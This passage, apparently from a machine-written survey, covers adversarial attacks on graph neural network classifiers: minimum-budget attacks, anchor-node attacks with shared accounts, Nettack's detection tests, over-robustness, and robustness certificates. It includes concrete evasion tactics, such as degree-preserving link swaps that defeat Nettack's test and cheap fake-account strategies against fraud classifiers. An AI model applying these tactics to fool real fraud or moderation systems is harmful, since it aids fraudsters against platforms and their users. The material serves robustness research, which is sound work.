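4. Choose the node with the lowest result, breaking ties in favour of the node with the most influence, and make the changes.
5. If the new adopter's influence is above a threshold, pay for k extra feature changes that make its future referrals more effective.
6. Recompute the budgets of nodes whose scores have changed, and repeat until there are enough adopters.

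The number from step 2 is only a found budget, because a single gradient doesn't reflect how the changes affect one another, and bisection can skip a smaller number that would work.

Step 3 lets DGI choose a higher-cost node if flipping it also flips others. Suppose flipping one node takes two changes and gains one adopter, while flipping another takes four changes and gains five. Their adjusted budgets are 2 − 1 = 1 and 4 − 5 = −1, so DGI chooses the second. But the subtraction treats each adopter as worth one unit of cost. If every change cost 10, the adjusted budgets would be 19 and 35, and DGI would choose the first node, even though it costs 20 per adopter and the second costs 8. Dividing the cost by the number of new adopters would avoid this problem.

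To estimate a node's influence, DGI temporarily switches on the k features that would most help it to convert others. It then averages the gradients for links from that node to all non-adopters, counting negative gradients as zero. Sharma and Singh tested three versions of DGI. Base uses influence only to break ties, Fixed switches on the extra features for every chosen node, and Dynamic does so only for chosen nodes above the threshold. The table shows the number of changes needed to reach 500 adopters on three graphs of about 1,050 nodes each. Sharma and Singh adapted MiBTack and GradArgmax, an older gradient attack, to change features as well as links.

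| Graph and classifier | GradArgmax | MiBTack | Base | Fixed | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flixster, GCN | 1,012 | 843 | 791 | 831 | 667 |
| Flixster, GraphSAGE | 625 | 583 | 543 | 571 | 494 |
| Epinions, GCN | 5,893 | 2,828 | 3,342 | 1,985 | 1,893 |
| Epinions, GraphSAGE | 859 | 866 | 1,099 | 1,297 | 803 |
| Ciao, GCN | 2,620 | 5,111 | 3,525 | 2,221 | 2,096 |
| Ciao, GraphSAGE | 972 | 1,035 | 856 | 1,094 | 821 |

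Dynamic needed the fewest changes in every case, between 7% and 33% fewer than the better of the two older attacks. Part of this lead comes from tuning, because Sharma and Singh chose k and the threshold by grid search. A threshold at either extreme makes Dynamic behave much like Base or Fixed, so it should rarely do worse than either. Base, which skips the extra changes, needed more changes than MiBTack on Epinions with both classifiers.

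Sharma and Singh also added DGI's parts one at a time, starting from GradArgmax. Only the extra feature purchases lowered the cost in every setting, although the paper says that each part did. Choosing nodes by computed budget raised the cost on Ciao with a GCN from 2,620 to 4,231, and breaking ties by influence raised it in three of the six settings. It therefore seems that always taking the cheapest next node is a poor way to minimise a campaign's total cost, and that it is often worth paying more early on for a customer who can convert others.

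Larger and denser graphs needed far fewer changes. On a Flixster graph with 3,000 nodes and about 30,000 links, a faster version of DGI reached 500 adopters with 195 changes against a GCN and 87 against GraphSAGE. The graph started with about ten adopters, and flipping each of the others separately would take at least one change, so their separate minimum budgets must add up to at least about 490. The campaign minimum against the GCN is less than half of that total, and it could be lower than 195, since the method did not prove that fewer changes would fail.

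### Paying once for an account

Fake links often require accounts that the attacker has bought, created or hijacked. A cost function that includes them would be

cost = Σ prices of accounts controlled + Σ prices of links changed,

where each account counts once, however many links it makes. Suppose that 100 targets need five new links each, an account costs 10 and a link costs 1. Using new accounts for every target costs 5,000 + 500 = 5,500. Using the same five accounts for all the targets costs 50 + 500 = 550.

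*Graph Universal Adversarial Attacks* (Zang, Xie and colleagues, 2020) introduced an attack of this kind, called GUA. It finds a small set of "anchor" nodes that work against almost any target. To attack a node, GUA flips the link between that node and each anchor, adding the link if absent and deleting it if present.

GUA gives each node a value between 0 and 1 for how strongly it acts as an anchor. It goes through the training nodes, and whenever the current anchors fail to flip a node, it makes the smallest change to the values that would flip it. It then scales the values to a preset length to keep the set of anchors small. After each pass, nodes with values above 0.5 become the anchors. The search stops once the anchors flip more than 90% of the training nodes or GUA reaches its limit on passes. This resembles a required-result problem, but GUA controls the number of anchors through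 the preset length rather than minimising it.

On Cora, an average of 7.9 anchors flipped 84% of targets for a GCN, and in one run six anchors flipped just over 80%. On Polblogs, 27 anchors flipped only 43%. Even hundreds of random anchors flipped fewer than 40% of the Cora targets.

The anchors usually belonged to one class, and nearly every flipped target moved into that class. GUA therefore flipped 96.5% of the Cora nodes outside the anchors' class but none of those inside it. A single set of anchors may be unable to flip every target, however many anchors it contains.

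Whether GUA costs less than MiBTack depends on how much an account costs relative to a link. Against a GCN on Cora, MiBTack needed about 1.3 link changes per target, compared with GUA's 7.9. For 1,000 targets, that is 1,300 links and up to 1,300 accounts for MiBTack, and 7,900 links and eight accounts for GUA. GUA would cost less in total if an account costs more than about five times as much as a link. This comparison favours GUA because it ignores the 16% of targets that GUA missed and the accounts that MiBTack might reuse by chance.

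A more serious problem is that GUA changes the graph for one target at a time and starts from the original graph for the next, so its success rates don't measure how well a ring would do if it attacked all its targets at once. An anchor with five links would have six after one attack, but might have 1,005 after 1,000 simultaneous attacks. In one round of a GCN's mixing, its weight at each target would then be about a twelfth of its weight in GUA's test.

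*GUAP* (Zang, Chen and Yuan, 2023) injects new nodes as anchors, so the attacker doesn't have to hijack existing accounts. It also trains the new nodes' links so that other nodes keep their predicted classes. Adding 1% more nodes (about 27) flipped 91% of targets on Cora, and adding 5% flipped 53% on Polblogs. GUAP also attacks one target at a time.

Huanzhang Zhu's master's thesis at McMaster University, *Multifaceted Anchor Nodes Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2024), addresses the limits of a single anchor set. Its attack, MFAN, trains two sets by default, along with a small GCN that chooses which set to use on each target. Zhu counts the accounts used on one target separately from those controlled for all targets, so with two sets of five, MFAN uses five accounts per target but controls ten.

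Some of Zhu's comparisons give each attack the same number of accounts per target, which lets MFAN control twice as many in total. The next table instead uses Zhu's figures to compare the attacks when they control the same total number of accounts. It gives the percentage of targets for which a GCN's prediction changed.

| Graph | Accounts controlled | GUA | GUAP | MFAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 93.8 |
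| Citeseer | 10 | 80.4 | 82.2 | 92.4 |
| Wiki | 10 | 90.9 | 90.7 | 92.6 |
| Pubmed | 10 | 53.5 | 56.1 | 59.5 |
| Facebook | 20 | 26.6 | 29.1 | 27.4 |

MFAN still led on four of the five graphs, while changing half as many links per target. MFAN maximises success with a limited number of accounts, but the same experiments also show roughly how many accounts are needed to reach a required success rate. Ten accounts were enough for MFAN to flip 90% of the Cora targets one at a time. GUAP reached 89.3% with 20 accounts and passed 90% with 40, while GUA was still just short of 90% with 40.

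With five accounts per set, adding a second set of anchors raised the share of flipped Cora targets from 81% to 95%, but a third added only half a percentage point. Zhu attributes this to the first two sets already covering most of the targets that a third could flip. GUA's results suggest a more specific reason, that a second set from another class can flip the nodes that the first cannot. This is a guess, because Zhu doesn't report the anchors' classes.

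MFAN's anchors, trained on a GCN, also worked on other models. With five accounts per target on Cora, they changed 85% of the predictions of both a graph attention network and node2vec, which learns from links alone. The node2vec figure probably overstates the effect. Attacks that changed fewer than 1% of the GCN's predictions still appeared to change about 16% of node2vec's on Cora and 37% on Citeseer, so many of node2vec's predictions seem to differ for reasons unrelated to the attack.

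The classifiers in these experiments are fairly old, and the neural ones all date from 2018 or earlier. DGI's results are for GCN and GraphSAGE, and the tests of Wang and Gong's attack and of MFAN add graph attention networks, node2vec and several methods based on belief propagation or random walks. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) applies universal attacks to graphs whose nodes carry text. Its attack, Badgraph, lowered accuracy by more than 27% with each of the three GNNs it used to find influential nodes, but that figure measures the damage, not the least cost of causing it.

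## Whether a cheap change goes unnoticed and leaves the true class intact

Counting changes is a sensible way to measure an attack only if fewer changes are harder to notice and a small perturbation leaves the node's true class intact. Both assumptions come from work on images, where a person can look at the altered picture and check that it still shows the same thing, but nobody can inspect a large graph this way.

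Zügner and colleagues doubted that a budget alone would keep an attack hidden, especially when a target needs many changes. Nettack therefore allows only changes that pass two tests, one on links and one on features.

### Nettack's test on degrees

In many real networks, the number of nodes with d links falls roughly in proportion to d^(−α), which is called a power law. Zügner and colleagues argue that a graph with a very different degree distribution would be easy to tell apart from the original. They estimate the exponent as

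α ≈ 1 + n / Σ ln(d_i / (d_min − ½)),

where the sum runs over the n nodes with at least d_min links. Nettack makes this estimate for the original graph, for the altered graph, and for the degrees of both pooled together. If l is the log-likelihood of a set of degrees under its fitted power law, the test statistic is

Λ = 2 · [l(original) + l(altered) − l(pooled)].

Λ is zero when one power law fits both graphs as well as two separate ones do, and it grows as the graphs diverge. Nettack rejects any change that would raise Λ to about 0.004 or more. The threshold is strict, because two sets of degrees drawn independently from the same power law would exceed it 95% of the time. (The printed formula for l adds a term that a power law requires it to subtract, so the true percentage may differ.)

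The test limits how many links an attacker can add. By a rough calculation with the standard likelihood, a graph with 2,000 counted nodes and an exponent of 2.5 can gain about four new links between nodes that start with three links each before it fails the test. But Λ depends only on the number of counted nodes and the sum of the logarithms of their degrees, so an attacker can offset additions with deletions elsewhere. Nodes that stay below d_min aren't counted.

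*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple way to evade any test of this kind. Suppose one link joins fraudsters i and j, and another joins honest accounts u and v. The attacker replaces these with a link between i and v and a link between u and j. Every account keeps its degree, so Λ stays at zero, but both links now join a fraudster to an honest account. Repeating the swap could turn a graph where accounts mostly link to their own class into one where they mostly link to the other.

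### Which words may appear together

Nettack's other test applies to added features. Two features count as connected if they occur together at some node of the original graph. If S is the set of features that node u has at the start, and d_j is the number of features connected to feature j, the score for adding feature i is

p(i) = (1/|S|) · Σ 1/d_j,

where the sum runs over the features j in S that are connected to i. This is the probability that a random walk starting at one of u's features reaches i in one step. Nettack allows the addition if the score is more than half of the highest possible score, which a feature connected to everything in S would get. Removing a feature is always allowed, since it creates no new combination.

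Suppose a paper's abstract contains two words, a specialised one connected to 10 others and a common one connected to 100. The highest possible score is ½ · (1/10 + 1/100) = 0.055, and the threshold is half that, 0.0275. A new word that has appeared with the specialised word but not the common one scores 0.05 and passes, while one that has appeared with only the common word scores 0.005 and fails.

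On Cora-ML, the rule affected which words Nettack changed. In papers on neural networks, the words it changed most often without the tests included "david", which no paper in that class had used. With the tests, they included "probability", "bayesian" and "inference", which were already common in that class. The attack still worked with both tests, so they seem to hinder the attacker little.

One of the classes in Cora-ML is "probabilistic models". If an attacker adds "bayesian" and "inference" to an abstract about neural networks, the words look natural partly because they are real evidence for that class. A rule that makes a change harder to notice can therefore also make it more likely that the true class has changed.

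### Changes that the tests allow

The degree test does not account for what two linked nodes have in common. A new link between a genetics paper and a robotics paper affects Λ exactly as much as a link between two genetics papers with the same degrees.

Nettack's degree-distribution test also covers the graph as a whole, so it gives little protection against many changes around one node. Under Nettack's budget of degree plus two, an attacker can delete all of a node's links and add two new ones, provided the test statistic Λ stays within its limit. In a social network, anyone who looked at that account would see that all its old contacts were gone.

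The number of changes is also an imperfect measure of how noticeable an attack is. Deleting an account's only link counts as one change, while deleting one link from each of ten accounts with 100 links counts as ten. The ten deletions are probably harder to spot, because each account keeps 99% of its links. How noticeable a change is seems to depend on the share of a node's links it affects as well as on the total number of changes.

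### Keeping linked nodes similar

Some defences look for dissimilar neighbours directly. JacGCN, described earlier, removes links between nodes that share few features, and Liu and colleagues tested their 2025 injection attack against three defended models chosen for the same kind of threat. One common measure compares a node's features X_u with a weighted sum of its neighbours' features,

r_u = Σ_j X_j / √(d_j · d_u),

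usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. Injected nodes with unusual features produce a group of very low similarities that a defender can filter out.

An attacker can respond by adding a similarity term to the attack's objective. Liu and colleagues tested such a term, the harmonious adversarial objective (HAO), with three older injection attacks. The table shows accuracy on Cora for one of those attacks, ATDGIA, and for their own attack. The columns give the number of injected nodes as a percentage of the graph's nodes.

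| Attack | Undefended, 1% | Undefended, 3% | Undefended, 5% | Defended, 1% | Defended, 3% | Defended, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATDGIA | 97.3 | 92.4 | 89.8 | 99.6 | 98.7 | 98.3 |
| ATDGIA with HAO | 98.5 | 96.1 | 92.4 | 98.2 | 95.5 | 90.8 |
| Liu and colleagues' attack | 95.6 | 88.1 | 81.5 | 95.6 | 88.0 | 81.8 |

Against undefended models, ATDGIA with the similarity term had to add nodes equal to 5% of the graph's total to do the damage that 3% did without it. The term therefore raised the attacker's node budget by two thirds, or about 50 nodes on Cora. The effect varied widely between attacks. For AGIA, another of the three, the term changed the result by only 0.3 points on Cora at 5%. For TDGIA on Citeseer, 5% with the term did less damage than 3% without it.

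Against defended models, the similarity term reduced the budget ATDGIA needed. The attack did slightly more damage by adding 1% more nodes with the term than by adding 5% more without it. A cost measure that ignores detection would rank the two versions in the wrong order for an attacker who faces a filter.

Liu and colleagues' own attack injects near-copies of its targets and links each copy to its target and some of the target's neighbours. It did almost the same damage with and without defences, which suggests that making injected nodes similar to existing ones need not require a larger budget. The comparison with older attacks is confounded, though, because this attack also queries the victim model as it searches, while the older ones rely on a surrogate. A search for duplicates might also easily find a near-copy of an existing account.

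Similarity limits are less useful against attacks that change links between existing nodes. Gosch and colleagues point out that such attacks barely shift the distribution of the measure above, so there is no group of unusual nodes to exclude. The attacker can also look for nodes of another class whose features resemble the target's.

### When the correct answer changes too

Gosch and colleagues studied whether small perturbations preserve the true class by generating graphs from a known recipe, the contextual stochastic block model:

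1. Give each node one of two classes at random.
2. Draw its features from a bell curve centred on its class's mean. The two means are K standard deviations apart.
3. Link each pair of nodes with probability p if they share a class and q if they don't.

They set p to 0.63% and q to 0.15% in graphs of 1,000 nodes, so that a node averages about 3.2 links within its class and 0.7 outside it, as in Cora. For each value of K, they generated ten graphs and added 1,000 test nodes to each, one at a time.

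Because the recipe is known, the best possible classifier, called the Bayes classifier, is also known. It picks the more likely class given the node's features, its links and the other nodes' classes. Gosch and colleagues treat its prediction as the true class. An altered graph counts as adversarial only if the Bayes classifier's prediction stays the same and the tested model's prediction, which was correct before, changes. If the Bayes classifier's prediction changes and the tested model's doesn't, the model is over-robust.

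The table shows the percentage of test nodes whose true class changed when the attacker added links to nodes of the other class. The first row gives the Bayes classifier's accuracy without links, which indicates how informative the features are.

| | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from features alone | 59.0 | 68.4 | 83.4 | 92.6 | 99.3 |
| 1 link added | 11.2 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
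| 2 links | 31.2 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 links | 53.8 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| As many links as the node has | 60.0 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| Two more than the node has | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

At K = 1, Nettack's usual budget of degree plus two is enough to change the true class of almost every node. A model that kept the same predictions under every attack within that budget would therefore misclassify nearly all of these nodes once their true class had changed. This problem mostly disappears when features are very informative.

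These figures show what a budget permits. An attack that stops as soon as the model's answer changes may use far fewer links, so the last row has little relevance to the perturbations that a minimum-budget search finds. The rows for one and two links are more relevant.

### How much robustness is over-robustness

Gosch and colleagues measure over-robustness by counting the changes a model withstands and calculating what share of them leave the node with a different true class. If a model's prediction stays the same through five changes but the fourth alters the true class, the fourth and fifth count, so the share is 40%. They divide each node's counts by its degree before averaging. The table gives this share for a GCN when the budget equals the target node's degree.

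| Attack | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the most similar nodes of the other class | 30.3 | 25.7 | 14.1 |
| Nettack | 11.4 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| GR-BCD | 7.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 |

The first attack is deliberately weak, because it adds links that should affect the GCN as little as possible. Under the two stronger attacks, the GCN's prediction usually changed before the true class did, so most of their successes at K = 1 and K = 2 were real errors by the model. This is reassuring for minimum-budget measurements, which also depend on strong attacks.

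At K = 0.5, the GCN's accuracy was only 71.5%, compared with 90.3% for the Bayes classifier. The GCN uses the features of a node's neighbours but not their known classes, and the features carry little information at this K. Adding label propagation, which spreads the known classes along links, raised accuracy to 86.1% and cut over-robustness under the weak attack from 30.3% to 20.9%.

Over-robustness can also distort comparisons between models. Under an attack that added random links to the other class, label propagation used alone looked like the least robust method by the usual count. When Gosch and colleagues counted only changes that preserved the true class, it was the most robust for K up to 0.5. Under strong attacks, the ranking was much the same with either count.

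### A node with one neighbour

The two assumptions are weakest for a node with a single link. Deleting that link has a cost of only 1, but the account loses all its contacts, as in the earlier worked example where the minimum-cost attack removed all three neighbours. The result of the degree test barely changes. If d_min is 2 or more, the test excludes the target both before and after the deletion, so only its former neighbour's degree can affect Λ. The feature rule doesn't apply, and a similarity filter has no new link to remove.

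Adding a link instead may be harder to notice even for someone watching the account, because new accounts gain second contacts all the time.

The effect on the true class can be calculated from the block model. Each link to a node of one class multiplies the odds in favour of that class by about 4.2, which adds 1.44 to the log-odds. Ignoring a small term for absent links, the log-odds of the node's original class are

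K · x + 1.44 · (links to that class − links to the other class),

where x is how far the node's features lie towards its class's mean, measured from the midpoint in standard deviations. On average x is K/2, so at K = 1 the features contribute 0.5, about a third as much as one link.

A typical node with one link to its own class therefore has log-odds of 1.94, or a probability of 87%. Deleting the link removes the link evidence and lowers the log-odds to 0.5, or 62%. Adding a link to the other class instead cancels the evidence and has the same effect. Doing both reverses the evidence and lowers the probability to 28%, so two flips change the true class.

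Features vary from node to node, so some nodes change class after fewer flips than others. The next table uses the formula at K = 1 to show the percentage of nodes whose true class changes after a given number of the most effective flips. It includes only nodes that the Bayes classifier gets right before any flips.

| Flips | One link, to its own class | Four links, all to its own class |
|---|---|---|
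| 1 | 29 | 0 |
| 2 | 82 | 0 |
| 3 | 99 | 3 |
| 4 | 100 | 31 |
| 5 | 100 | 83 |

### How far this carries over to real graphs

The block model is much simpler than a real graph. It has two classes, links that are independent once the classes are known, and no nodes with very many links. Gosch and colleagues found similar over-robustness in a second synthetic model whose degrees follow a power law. In that model, switching Nettack's degree test on or off made almost no difference, which supports the argument that the test doesn't protect the true class.

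Real graphs have no known Bayes classifier, so nobody can measure over-robustness on them directly. On Cora-ML, Gosch and colleagues linked test nodes to similar-looking nodes of one wrong class until a GCN changed its prediction. Among nodes that started with one link, the median node kept its predicted class through more than ten added links. They suspect that the GCN is over-robust on the most resistant quarter of nodes, but don't claim to have shown it.

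That result seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that attacking a GCN on Cora took only 1.3 flips per target. The set-ups differ, but the most likely explanation is the choice of links. A GCN can be very sensitive to a few well-chosen neighbours and barely respond to ten ordinary ones, so the same node can be both easy to attack and over-robust.

It is also unclear what "true class" means. In the block model, a node's class is fixed before its links exist, so an attacker's later changes affect only which class the evidence favours. A fraudster who adds three links to honest customers is still a fraudster, and a model that keeps classifying the account as fraudulent is right, even though Gosch and colleagues would call it over-robust. Their definition fits better when the links reflect real behaviour. In their example, an attacker takes over an honest user's account and tries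 to stay undetected, and a model that keeps its old prediction is wrong.

### What low-degree nodes show

Low-degree nodes remain good targets for an attacker, who benefits from a wrong label whether or not a better classifier could have avoided it, but successful attacks on them are weaker evidence of a fault in the model. In the block model at K = 1, a single flip would also defeat the best possible classifier on 29% of the one-link nodes in the last table. A minimum budget of 1 for these nodes reflects how little information the graph contains about them.

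The same budget is stronger evidence of a model error at a node with several links. If one or two flips fool a GCN at a node with four links to its own class, the true class has almost certainly not changed, and the model has made an error that the Bayes classifier would avoid. A minimum budget is therefore most informative when compared with that of the best available reference classifier at the same node. On real graphs, the reference can only approximate the Bayes classifier, and its errors would affect the comparison.

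## How far a measured minimum can be trusted

If an attack flips a node's predicted class with five link changes, the node's minimum budget is at most five. If the attack fails, the minimum could still be low, because a better search might succeed, as EvA did on nodes that PRBCD couldn't flip. A certificate gives a lower bound. If it proves that no perturbation of two or fewer changes flips the node, the minimum is at least three. Combined with the successful five-change attack, this puts the minimum at three, four or five.

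### Upper and lower bounds

The table shows four invented nodes that the classifier gets right on the unchanged graph.

| Node | Cheapest attack found | Largest certified budget | Minimum budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 3 to 5 |
| D | None within 10 | 0 | 1 or more |

The bounds meet for A and B, so their minimum budgets are known exactly. The gap for D is too wide to tell whether the node is very robust and the certificate too weak to prove it, or the node is fragile and the attack too weak to flip its prediction.

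The attack and the certificate also bound accuracy. At a budget of 2, the attack flips only A, which leaves 75% accuracy, and the certificate covers only B and C, which guarantees 50%. Accuracy would therefore be between 50% and 75% if an attacker could make the best two changes against each node separately.

The two bounds can be combined only if they apply to the same classifier, the same permitted changes and the same costs for those changes. A proof that no two link deletions change a node's predicted class doesn't give a lower bound for an attacker who can also add links.

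### A certificate for PageRank-based classifiers

Bojchevski and Günnemann certify a classifier called π-PPNP. It computes class scores for each node from the node's own features, then averages these scores over the graph. The weights are the personalised PageRank scores described earlier, from a random walk that follows a random outgoing link with probability α = 0.85 and otherwise jumps back to the target t. If π_t(u) is the share of time the walk spends at node u, and H_u,c is u's own score for class c, the margin of t's class y over class c is

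m(t) = Σ_u π_t(u) · (H_u,y − H_u,c).

Link changes affect π_t but not H. The attacker's best strategy is therefore to rearrange the fragile links so that the walk spends as much time as possible at nodes that favour c.

When the only limits are the per-node caps b_v, Bojchevski and Günnemann find the exact worst case by policy iteration, a standard method for sequential decision problems:

1. Give each node u a reward r_u = H_u,c − H_u,y, the amount by which it favours the rival class.
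2. Compute x_u, the total reward that a walk from u collects on average before it jumps back. This equals r_u plus α times the average x of the nodes that u links to.
3. At each node, compare every fragile link with the current average x of the node's neighbours. Adding a link to j scores x_j minus the average, and deleting one scores the average minus x_j.
4. Go back to the node's original links and make up to b_v flips, taking the highest positive scores.
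5. Repeat from step 2 until the chosen flips stay the same.

Suppose a node is allowed one flip. Its neighbours have totals of 2, 1 and −3, which average 0, the attacker could add a neighbour with a total of 4, and no flip changes these totals. In the first round, adding the neighbour scores 4 and deleting the −3 neighbour scores 3, so the algorithm chooses the addition, which raises the average to 1. Against this new average, the addition scores 3 and the deletion 4, so the algorithm switches to the deletion, which raises the average to 1.5. The deletion still scores higher in the third round, so the algorithm stops.

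The best flips depend on the two classes but not on the target node, so one run per pair of classes is enough to certify every node in the graph. Cora-ML has seven classes and needs at most 49 runs. Even with 10,000 fragile links, the algorithm needed only a few iterations and finished within seconds.

The method is exact, so for every node, either the worst-case margin is positive and the node is safe, or the algorithm has found a graph that fools the classifier.

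However, an exact answer under per-node caps can still leave the minimum budget uncertain. Suppose the cap b_v is 3 at every node. Any perturbation of three or fewer changes satisfies these caps, so a certified node has a minimum budget of at least 4. But for a node that fails, the graph that fools the classifier may contain three changes at each of thousands of nodes, and that total is a very weak upper bound on the minimum budget. Where Bojchevski and Günnemann's degree-based rule sets a cap of zero, the certificate doesn't rule out that a single change there could fool the classifier.

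### Adding a global cap

A global cap B would bound the minimum budget directly, but it makes the problem NP-hard. Bojchevski and Günnemann therefore solve an easier problem in which the attacker pays less than the full price for some changes. The charge for a change at node i is

(how often the walk visits i) / (the most it could visit i under the per-node caps),

which is at most 1. If the walk visits two nodes half as often as it could, changing one link at each costs 0.5 + 0.5, so a budget of 1 pays for both.

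The attacker in this relaxed problem can do everything a real attacker can, and sometimes more, so the worst-case margin is never higher than the true one. A negative margin doesn't show whether the node is robust, so Bojchevski and Günnemann then apply the suggested flips to the real graph and check whether the prediction changes. The relaxed problem is a linear program, and its running time grew in proportion to the number of links.

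Bojchevski and Günnemann plot the certified shares instead of listing them. The share falls as the caps rise. Training the classifier to have a large worst-case margin increased the share by up to about 13%. On Citeseer, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, also rose from 0.70 to 0.72 or 0.73, depending on the loss function. Lowering α had a similar effect on robustness because the walk then depends less on distant nodes, and it reduced accuracy by at most 0.5%.

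The certified shares are higher than they would be for an unrestricted attacker because Bojchevski and Günnemann assume the attacker cannot delete the links of a spanning tree, a minimal set of links that connects the graph. This keeps every node reachable. On Cora-ML, the tree contains roughly a third of all links. If a node has only one link, that link always belongs to the tree, so the certificates don't cover attacks that delete it.

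### Randomised smoothing

The PageRank certificate doesn't apply to an ordinary GCN, which has a ReLU between its layers. Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, but its certificates hold only with a chosen level of confidence. If each certificate has a 1% chance of being wrong, about ten out of 1,000 could be invalid. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) therefore doesn't compare smoothing with its own method, which gives a definite answer.

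### Exact verification

An exact verifier either proves that no perturbation within a given budget changes the node's predicted class or finds one that does. The minimum budget is the smallest at which it finds an attack. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) calls the largest budget at which no attack succeeds the robustness radius, so the minimum budget is the radius plus one.

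Their tool, RobLight, starts by marking every fragile link as "unknown". It then works as follows:

1. Set the unknown links to their original state and run the classifier. If the prediction is wrong, this graph is a successful attack.
2. Otherwise, calculate the lowest and highest value that each score could take, layer by layer, over all possible states of the unknown links. If the correct class's lowest score is above every other class's highest, no attack exists in this branch. (The printed inequality is the wrong way round.)
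3. If neither test settles the question, pick an unknown link and split the problem in two. One branch flips the link and uses one unit of budget, and the other keeps it as it was. Repeat in both branches.

The number of branches can double with every fragile link, so the bounds in step 2 have to be tight enough to close most branches early. The budget helps tighten them. Suppose a node sums the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from its neighbours, and the attacker can delete any of these links. Without a budget, the lowest possible sum is 0. With a budget of 2, at least three neighbours remain, so the sum can't fall below 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

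Liu and colleagues' tool, GNNEV, instead turns the classifier and the permitted changes into equations and inequalities for a commercial solver. It starts with only the last layer and adds earlier layers one at a time. If the solver proves that no attack is possible with only some of the layers included, the node is safe and the tool can skip the remaining layers. GNNEV also handles feature changes. In one test on an Amazon fraud dataset, an attacker who could change only the length of the username, within a range of 1 to 10, could flip 29.1% of nodes for a classifier that averages over neighbours.

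The published tests are small. Liu and colleagues verified three-layer networks with 32 values per node in the hidden layers. When the attacker could make two deletions, GNNEV finished every Cora node within 40 seconds and every Citeseer node within 120. But it only checked whether the attacker could push the node into one particular wrong class, which is easier than checking them all. If a Cora node passed, an attacker might still be able to push it into any of the other five wrong classes. Liu and colleagues checked all wrong classes in later experiments.

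RobLight also ran on Cora, Citeseer and three web graphs of 183 to 251 nodes. Liu and colleagues say RobLight outperforms their own tool, although it handles only link changes and doesn't produce a proof that other software can check. Lu and colleagues say exact verification is still limited to very small networks, such as those with three layers.

Allowing only deletions also keeps the problem small. In the directed version of Cora that Lu and colleagues use, each node has two incoming links on average. If every node had exactly two, a three-layer network's prediction for a node would depend on at most 14 links, and there would be only 105 ways to delete one or two of them. Some real neighbourhoods are much larger. If the attacker can add links, the target alone has about 2,700 possible new neighbours, which make more than 3.6 million possible pairs.

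For this reason, Liu and colleagues allow additions only from a small random sample of absent links. The resulting minimum budget is exact for the sampled links, but it is only an upper bound if the attacker can choose any link, because a link outside the sample might lower it. Anyone who reports that a node has been "exactly verified" therefore has to list the links the attacker could change.

*Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) verifies networks under small changes to the features of nodes and links. It reports consistently high verification rates, with little difference when link features could change as well as node features. These guarantees cover numerical changes up to a given size, so they can't be converted into a number of added or deleted links.

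### Which nodes the test includes

When an attacker can add or remove any link in the graph, most published minimum budgets for a GCN come from attacks, so they are upper bounds on the true minimum. Averages also depend on which nodes the researchers attack. Suppose 95% of a graph's nodes have a minimum budget of 1 and the rest, all highly connected, need 20. The average is 1.95 for a representative sample, but 4.8 if a fifth of the sample comes from the highly connected nodes. The median is 1 in both cases.

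*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) is the largest test of such choices. Ngo, Alom and colleagues compared six published attacks and one simple baseline on six graphs, with four undefended classifiers and nine defended ones. For each node they tried fixed budgets of one to five changes, under both evasion and poisoning. The study took 453,461 training runs, including 354,501 to tune the models. On most graphs they used five random splits of the data and three runs per split.

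Many earlier studies copied Nettack's selection of 40 targets, with ten high-margin nodes, ten low-margin nodes and 20 random ones. Ngo and colleagues argue that this includes too few high-degree nodes. They used 50 targets, all correctly classified before the attack: ten each with the highest degree, lowest degree, highest margin and lowest margin, and ten chosen at random.

Choosing targets by degree made the attacks look much weaker than choosing them by margin or at random. It lowered the misclassification rate by 9.8% on average, and by 22.59% for a GCN on Pubmed with one change. These figures may be percentage points, because the paper elsewhere calls a rise from 27.76% to 32.48% a "4.72% relative increase". In poisoning attacks on the undefended classifiers, between 5% and 28% of the high-degree targets were misclassified.

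The new selection is deliberately varied and only a fifth of its targets are random, so its averages aren't representative either. Readers who want to know about a typical node need the results for the random group.

The table shows the percentage of targets misclassified after one link change, with the classifier unchanged. GNNGuard is a defence that removes links between dissimilar nodes, and GOttack is a 2025 attack that chooses links by their structural position.

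| Attack | Cora, GCN | Cora, GNNGuard | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, GNNGuard | Pubmed, GCN | Pubmed, GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 13.2 | 6.3 | 15.2 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 6.5 |
| FGA | 27.9 | 6.7 | 25.5 | 3.3 | 35.6 | 3.6 |
| Nettack | 29.6 | 6.8 | 28.1 | 4.7 | 33.7 | 2.9 |
| Projected gradient | 29.3 | 6.8 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 34.1 | 2.5 |
| PRBCD | 32.1 | 8.1 | 34.5 | 3.1 | 29.6 | 4.3 |
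| SGA | 26.3 | 8.4 | 23.5 | 4.0 | 34.3 | 3.5 |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 8.4 | 25.6 | 4.7 | 35.9 | 3.1 |

The best attack on the Cora GCN flipped 32% of targets with one change, compared with an estimated 68% or more in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Much of the gap is probably because Zhang and colleagues chose their targets at random and their attacker knew the model's weights, while the attacks in the benchmark relied on a surrogate model.

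### Rankings and tuning

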